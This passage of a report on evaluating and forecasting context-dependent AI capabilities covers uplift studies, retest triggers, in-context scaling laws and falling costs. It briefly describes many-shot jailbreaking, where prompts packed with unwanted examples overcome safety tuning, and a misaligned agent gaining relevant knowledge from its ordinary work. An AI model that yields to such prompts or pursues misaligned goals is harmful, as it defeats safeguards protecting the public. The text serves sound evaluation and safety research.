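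An evaluation with a realistic budget also needs a comparison without the model. If people with the same manuals and practice solve 43% of the tasks without the model, a model that scores 45% may add little to the danger, though it could still let more people attempt the attack or do it faster. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons includes such a comparison, since it depends on whether the team would otherwise need a rare specialist, for example if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. The methods that Samwald and colleagues list include human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance.

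### Whether to supply expert guidance

Expert guidance can change a result more than additional practice can. In the skill-file experiments, for example, files written by people helped agents far more than files written by models. An evaluator may therefore greatly underestimate what an expert attacker could do by withholding such guidance, or greatly overestimate what a novice could do by supplying it.

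The threat scenario should determine what material evaluators give the model in context. If the attackers have only an undergraduate degree, the test can include public manuals and whatever the model writes for itself. If they are a well-resourced team, evaluators should ask a specialist to write the best possible guide, because the team could hire someone to do the same.

However, an expert has to write the guide only once. If it appears online, novices can use it too, and the expert-assisted score becomes the realistic one for them. Reporting both scores would therefore be more informative than choosing between them. In the invented case, suppose a specialist's guide raised the score from 45% to 70%. The evaluators would then know to reconsider their safeguards if a similar guide were published, even if the model hadn't changed.

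### The model or the deployed system

Testing models in a standard harness makes them easier to compare, and the results apply roughly to many products. Testing the deployed system includes its actual memory, tools and instructions, but a product update can make the results obsolete.

The Code applies to models, not to the systems that companies build around them. But under one of its recitals, assessments should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system's design, the other software involved and the computing resources available in use. For a company that sells its own agent, this suggests testing the agent as sold. That is not enough to assess misuse, because customers who can call the model from their own software can give it a better memory than the product has. The company should therefore also test the model in the strongest general-purpose harness it can reasonably build.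 The developer of an open-weight model does not control the systems it is deployed in, so only the test in the strong harness gives much protection against surprises.

Matching a realistic user works less well when the threat is the model itself. A misaligned agent may get documents and practice from its ordinary work, without a criminal to buy or arrange them. Evaluators should then match the experience that the deployment gives the agent. An agent with a persistent memory that spends three months repairing a company's software could learn a lot about how the company's systems work. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for misaligned systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Evaluators could copy the agent's memory after the three months and run the test tasks with and without it. If the score is 10% without the memory and 30% with it,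 the agent has learned something relevant from its work, whatever its goals are.

### When new memory or tools should trigger a retest

A pre-release result applies to the tested combination of model, tools and memory. Samwald and colleagues require developers to update their risk report when they have reasonable grounds to think their reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold. Examples of changes that can prompt an update include further training after the main stage, access to additional tools, more computing time when the model is used, and material changes in how people use the model or integrate it into other systems. Developers must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

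Suppose the company in the invented case releases its model without memory, based on the 25% score. Four months later it adds a feature that keeps notes between sessions. The weights are identical, but ordinary customers can now use the model under the conditions that produced the 45% score. This looks like a material change under the Code. If it also counts as a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a full reassessment before it releases the feature. The company might argue that it has changed only the surrounding product. That argument seems weak because the rule is meant to keep the risk assessment accurate, but clearer wording about memory would remove the doubt.

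Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes an additional analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new memory feature for an existing model would not clearly meet either condition, so its risks might not be analysed until the next regular report, up to six months later.

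Gradual learning is harder to deal with because there may be no single event that prompts a new evaluation. An agent that adds a few notes to its memory each day may perform very differently after six months without ever receiving an update. The Code allows developers to schedule lighter evaluations by elapsed time, computing use or access, so a developer could test a copy of the agent's memory every month. A small set of tasks would be enough for a first look. If the score rose by more than chance could explain, the developer would repeat the full evaluation with the accumulated memory in place. This might use less computing than continuous monitoring, since Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing resources.

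The retest schedule should also depend on how close the last result was to the threshold. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If two models both score 10% at first attempt, but one reaches only 12% after extensive practice while the other reaches 35%, the first can reasonably go longer without a retest.

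Developers cannot retest systems they do not know about, and another company may connect the model to its own memory store or users may privately pass notes to one another. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to monitor how people use their models and to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release. These evaluators must get the most capable version on the market and a version with the fewest safety measures, so they can try new tools and memory systems as they appear. They would also need enough time and computing power to let the model practise and find out what practice adds.

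## Forecasting capabilities that depend on context

Testing shows what a system can do now, but developers and governments also need estimates for next year, because safeguards and laws take time to prepare. For skills that depend on context, a forecast has to cover how well future models will use examples, documents and practice, and how much context people will be able to afford.

### Three models of growth

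In the *fixed-ceiling* model, pretraining determines what a language model can do, and context only reveals it. More examples help up to a limit, and a thorough search for good prompts will find almost everything the language model can do. Only new training adds abilities. The University of Bath's argument that language models are inherently safe relies on a similar view.

In the *smooth-growth* model, in-context learning improves gradually as models get larger and receive more examples, so a forecaster can extrapolate from measurements of today's models.

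In the *threshold* model, learning ability crosses a level at which many tasks become feasible at about the same time. Suppose an agent keeps notes while it practises, and each round of practice multiplies the number of errors in the notes by 1.1. After ten rounds, the notes contain 2.6 times as many errors as at the start. If a slightly better model multiplies the errors by 0.9 each round, its notes end up with about a third as many as at the start. The same skill at keeping notes would help with games, programming and laboratory work, so all of them could improve together.

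The three models predict different things:

| | Fixed ceiling | Smooth growth | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples or practice | Gains that stop at a plateau | Gains that shrink but continue | Little gain for weaker models, a lot for stronger ones |
| A more capable model | Better only where training added an ability | A little better at most tasks | Possibly much better at many tasks at once |
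| Best basis for a forecast | The training data and a search for good prompts | A measured curve | Tests of learning ability itself |

### A power law for examples

The simplest curve for smooth growth is a power law. If $E_1$ is the error with one example, the error with $n$ examples is

$$E(n) = E_1\, n^{-\alpha}$$

If the error is 40% at one example and the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.3, the error falls to about 20% at ten examples, 10% at a hundred and 5% at a thousand. Each halving of the error takes ten times as many examples. Going from one example to ten removes about 20 percentage points, while the next 90 examples remove only about ten.

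Real curves may level off above zero, for instance because some answers in the examples are wrong. A second curve, with a floor of 15%, is $E(n) = 25\%\times n^{-0.57} + 15\%$. With one, two and four examples, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point, so a forecaster who has tested only those cases can't tell which is right. With a hundred examples, the first curve gives an error of 10% and the second 17%.

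The exponent may also vary by task. *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025), a theoretical paper, derives an exponent of $1/(2(h+1))$ for the way error falls with the combined scale of model and training data, where $h$ is the number of levels in a task's hierarchy. Halving the error would then take 16 times the scale for a task with one level and about 1,000 times for a task with four. If real tasks behave this way, forecasts based on a curve measured on simple tasks would underestimate the scale needed for complicated ones.

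### The Bayesian alternative

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different curve by treating the model as a Bayesian learner that uses examples to decide which known task it faces. In the version with one right task and one alternative, the probability of the correct answer after $n$ examples is

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn}}$$

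Here $\rho_+$ is the prior, the probability the model assigns to the right task before any examples, and $\rho_-$ is the prior for the alternative. $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of a correct answer under each task. $K$ measures how strongly each example counts as evidence.

Suppose $P_+$ is 90%, $P_-$ is 30% and $K$ is 1. Each example then triples the odds in favour of the right task. The results for two different priors are as follows:

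| Examples | Correct answer, prior of 1% | Correct answer, prior of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 30% |
| 4 | 57% | 30% |
| 6 | 83% | 34% |
| 8 | 89% | 54% |
| 12 | 90% | 89% |

A power law gives its largest gains at the start, whereas the Bayesian curve can stay flat and then rise quickly. In the last column, an evaluator who stopped at four examples would see no progress, although eight more examples bring the model close to its limit, $P_+$. That limit is part of what the model had learned beforehand, so the Bayesian curve is a mathematical version of the fixed-ceiling model.

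Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with two kinds of power law and a logistic law, first on small transformers trained on artificial sequences. When they fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did best, with an average error of 4.9% of the mean value, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary power law. The other two did worse. All four were about equally accurate when fitted to whole curves.

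On seven released models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the average errors in fitting the curves were much larger, between 16.0% and 16.8%, and most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. For forecasting, the similar fits mean that the shape of a curve is weak evidence about what produces it, since a law based on the assumption that the model has already learned the task can fit as well as a law without that assumption.

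The Bayesian law is more useful for understanding safeguards. In many-shot jailbreaking, a user fills the prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour until the model copies it. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. According to their fits, tuning had lowered the prior on unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still produced it. The table shows why, since cutting the prior a hundredfold delays the rise by only about four examples. A model could therefore pass a safety test that uses short prompts but still behave unsafely with long ones.

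### Tests with hundreds of examples

Longer context windows let researchers test how far the gains continue. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues gave models up to thousands of examples of short texts sorted into categories, such as the type of request a bank customer is making (*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, 2024). Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five datasets.

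Part of this gain probably came from covering more categories. One dataset has 151 categories, so ten examples leave at least 141 without an example. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model mostly finds relevant examples in its prompt rather than combining them all into a more complex rule. In support, they found that performance stayed nearly the same when they largely stopped the examples from attending to one another. Choosing relevant examples for each question also mattered less as prompts grew. On the banking dataset, its advantage over choosing at random fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500.

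Two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, levelled off early on the dataset with 151 categories. Further examples reduced the number of invalid category names they produced but barely changed their accuracy. A forecast from the smaller model's curve would have overestimated the stronger models' gains on this task.

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, included both training and context in one formula. If $C$ is the amount of training computation and $n$ the length of the prompt, performance on a scale from 0 to 1 is

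$$P = \left(1-e^{-aC^{\alpha}}\right)\left(1-e^{-bn^{\beta}}\right)$$

as long as the prompt fits in the context window. Each bracket rises towards 1, and the constants differ by task.

Because the formula multiplies the brackets, the same context helps a better-trained model more. Suppose a long prompt raises the second bracket from 0.3 to 0.9. A model whose first bracket is 0.4 improves from 0.12 to 0.36, while a second model whose first bracket is 0.6 improves from 0.18 to 0.54. An evaluator who added the first model's gain of 0.24 to the second model's starting score would predict 0.42 instead of 0.54.

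The researchers fitted the formula to 12 variants of Llama 2, with prompts of up to 511 examples. The average error was 0.01 on arithmetic, 0.04 on common-sense questions and 0.01 on translation. They then predicted the scores of five other models on all three kinds of task. Thirteen of the 15 predictions were within 0.07. The worst was for Gemma 2 2B, which scored 0.26 higher than predicted on common-sense questions. This is fairly good evidence that average performance on familiar kinds of task is predictable, but a model that scored 0.26 higher than predicted on a dangerous capability could easily cross a threshold unexpectedly.

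### Where the curves break

Performance drops most abruptly when a prompt exceeds the context window. On a test of finding information in long texts, Montgomery and colleagues measured 82% accuracy for Llama 2 7B with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, its limit, and zero with prompts of about 8,000. After further training extended the limit to about 128,000 tokens, the model scored 66% with the 8,000-token prompts. Extrapolating from the original model's results would not have predicted this improvement, because it came from changing the model.

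Extra examples can also reduce accuracy before the context window is full. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), which trained a language model to learn from tables of data, the model's accuracy on one dataset rose to 96% with 256 examples and then fell to 82% with 512. A conventional method stayed above 99% with the same examples, so the drop came from the language model getting worse at using the data rather than from the extra data being misleading.

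Bertsch and colleagues saw almost no declines of this kind, so longer prompts are not always harmful. But when they grouped 1,169 examples by category instead of mixing them, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. A forecast based only on the number of examples would miss this drop.

Giving a model more time to reason can also worsen its performance. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, analysed a simple transformer that improves its estimate of a linear rule step by step. The training data determine how large those steps are. In their equations, each step multiplies the expected error in a given direction by roughly $1-\lambda/\gamma$, where $\lambda$ is how much the test inputs vary in that direction and $\gamma$ reflects how much the training inputs did. If $\lambda/\gamma$ is 0.5, each step halves the error. If it is 3,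 because the training inputs varied little in that direction, each step doubles the size of the error. Javanmard and colleagues conclude that more computation can harm performance when training has not sufficiently covered the skills a task needs.

A change in the training data could shift the whole curve, even for a model of the same size. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) separates two sources of error: picking the wrong task from the context, and performing badly on tasks that were not in training. Its theory predicts that training data with a larger share of rare and extreme tasks reduces the first kind of error but increases the second when training data is limited. Outsiders seldom know how a developer has changed the mix of data, so they may not know when an old curve no longer applies.

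### Whether learning follows general capability

If learning from context rose in step with general capability, forecasters could predict it using the broad measures they already have. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's expected score to its level on the index.

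On EBR-bench, a long board game that agents play ten times, Epoch AI compares each model's score with the score predicted from its general capability index. This helps identify models that play unusually well or badly for their index level, but it doesn't isolate learning. Two models with the same index level and the same score look the same in this comparison, even if one improved with practice and the other played that well from the start. Comparing the index with the learning score would show more directly how well general capability predicts learning.

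The comparison is also slightly circular, since Epoch AI includes EBR-bench in the index. The effect is probably small because the index covers dozens of benchmarks.

Epoch AI found that the highest index level had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Its results for learning on EBR-bench, however, showed no improvement in the year to July 2026, then a clear rise by October. At 14 points a year, the index would have risen by only three or four points between July and October.

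The threshold model predicts this pattern of a long flat period followed by a rapid rise, and scores on the unexplained games of ARC-AGI-3 also rose sharply in these months. But Epoch AI changed its test in August and September, for example by clarifying the agents' instructions and adding a version for several agents playing at once. Training on similar games may also explain part of the rise, in which case that part would not extend to every kind of task. In the machine-learning experiments by Qin and colleagues, experience still added almost nothing to the strongest models' final results. Learning ability seems to have jumped for games, but the evidence for a general threshold is weak.

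General capability still has some predictive value. Epoch AI has observed that more capable models tend to take better notes and gain more from practice. But a single index doesn't show differences that matter for particular threats. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall level of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a level of 164. Astra set a record in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the two models at the top of the index in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were among six that failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

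### How falling costs change the forecast

More people will be able to afford learning runs even if models stop improving at them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If learning runs got cheaper at the same rate, a run that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years.

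The rate at which prices fall varies considerably. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on game-based puzzles and 16 to 19 on mathematics. The decline is fastest when a score is newly achieved, at a factor of 75 a year, and slows to a factor of 4.7 a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At these rates, the $1,000 run could cost between $13 and $213 a year later.

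ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test of learning with the standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000. If the cost fell at the rate for game-based puzzles, the same result would cost between $2,600 and $3,700 a year later. That would bring it from a small company's budget within reach of many individuals.

Cheaper runs also allow more practice. Under the power law with an exponent of 0.3, practising 13 times as much reduces the error to 46% of its earlier level. An attacker with the same budget could therefore cut a 20% error to about 9% without a better model. This assumes that practice follows the same curve as examples, which nobody has established, and that the attacker has time for the extra attempts.

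Other expenses may not fall at the same rate. If $800 of the $1,000 pays for running the model and $200 pays for laboratory supplies whose price doesn't change, the run costs about $262 a year later, not $77. Learning runs that need expensive equipment or human supervision will get cheaper more slowly than runs done entirely on a computer, so falling prices probably matter more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

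*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the resulting problem for evaluators. Models do better when people spend more on running them, while the price of any given level of performance falls quickly. Evaluators can therefore estimate future capabilities by spending more on tests now. If a realistic attacker could spend $1,000 today, a test with a $13,000 budget gives a rough idea of what $1,000 might buy next year, though it would miss abilities that only a new model will have.

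### A predictable average and an unpredictable list

Tayyar Madabushi found in-context learning reassuring because it strengthens predictably with scale, and the evidence partly supports that premise. Montgomery and colleagues predicted most average scores quite well, and several simple curves describe how performance changes with more examples.

But developers can't tell from an average which tasks a model will be able to do. Suppose they test a model on 200 tasks, of which it solves 60, and correctly predict that the next model will solve those 60 and 20 more. Seven of the 140 unsolved tasks would be dangerous. If each unsolved task is equally likely to be among the 20, the next model has about a two-in-three chance of solving at least one of the seven, but the developers' forecast doesn't identify which.

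Curves for individual tasks would help, but fitting one requires results from that task. Arora and colleagues fitted curves to each model's behaviour on tasks they had already chosen and measured. Forecasters can't fit a curve for a dangerous use that nobody has thought to test, or for one on which every current model scores zero.

Predictability is reassuring when it applies to the dangerous task itself and gives people enough time to respond. If performance on a harmless stand-in for an attack improves steadily across several models and amounts of practice, developers can estimate when it will cross their threshold and prepare safeguards before then. They still need a safety margin in case performance suddenly departs from the trend. Other tasks could still improve unexpectedly even if average performance rises smoothly.
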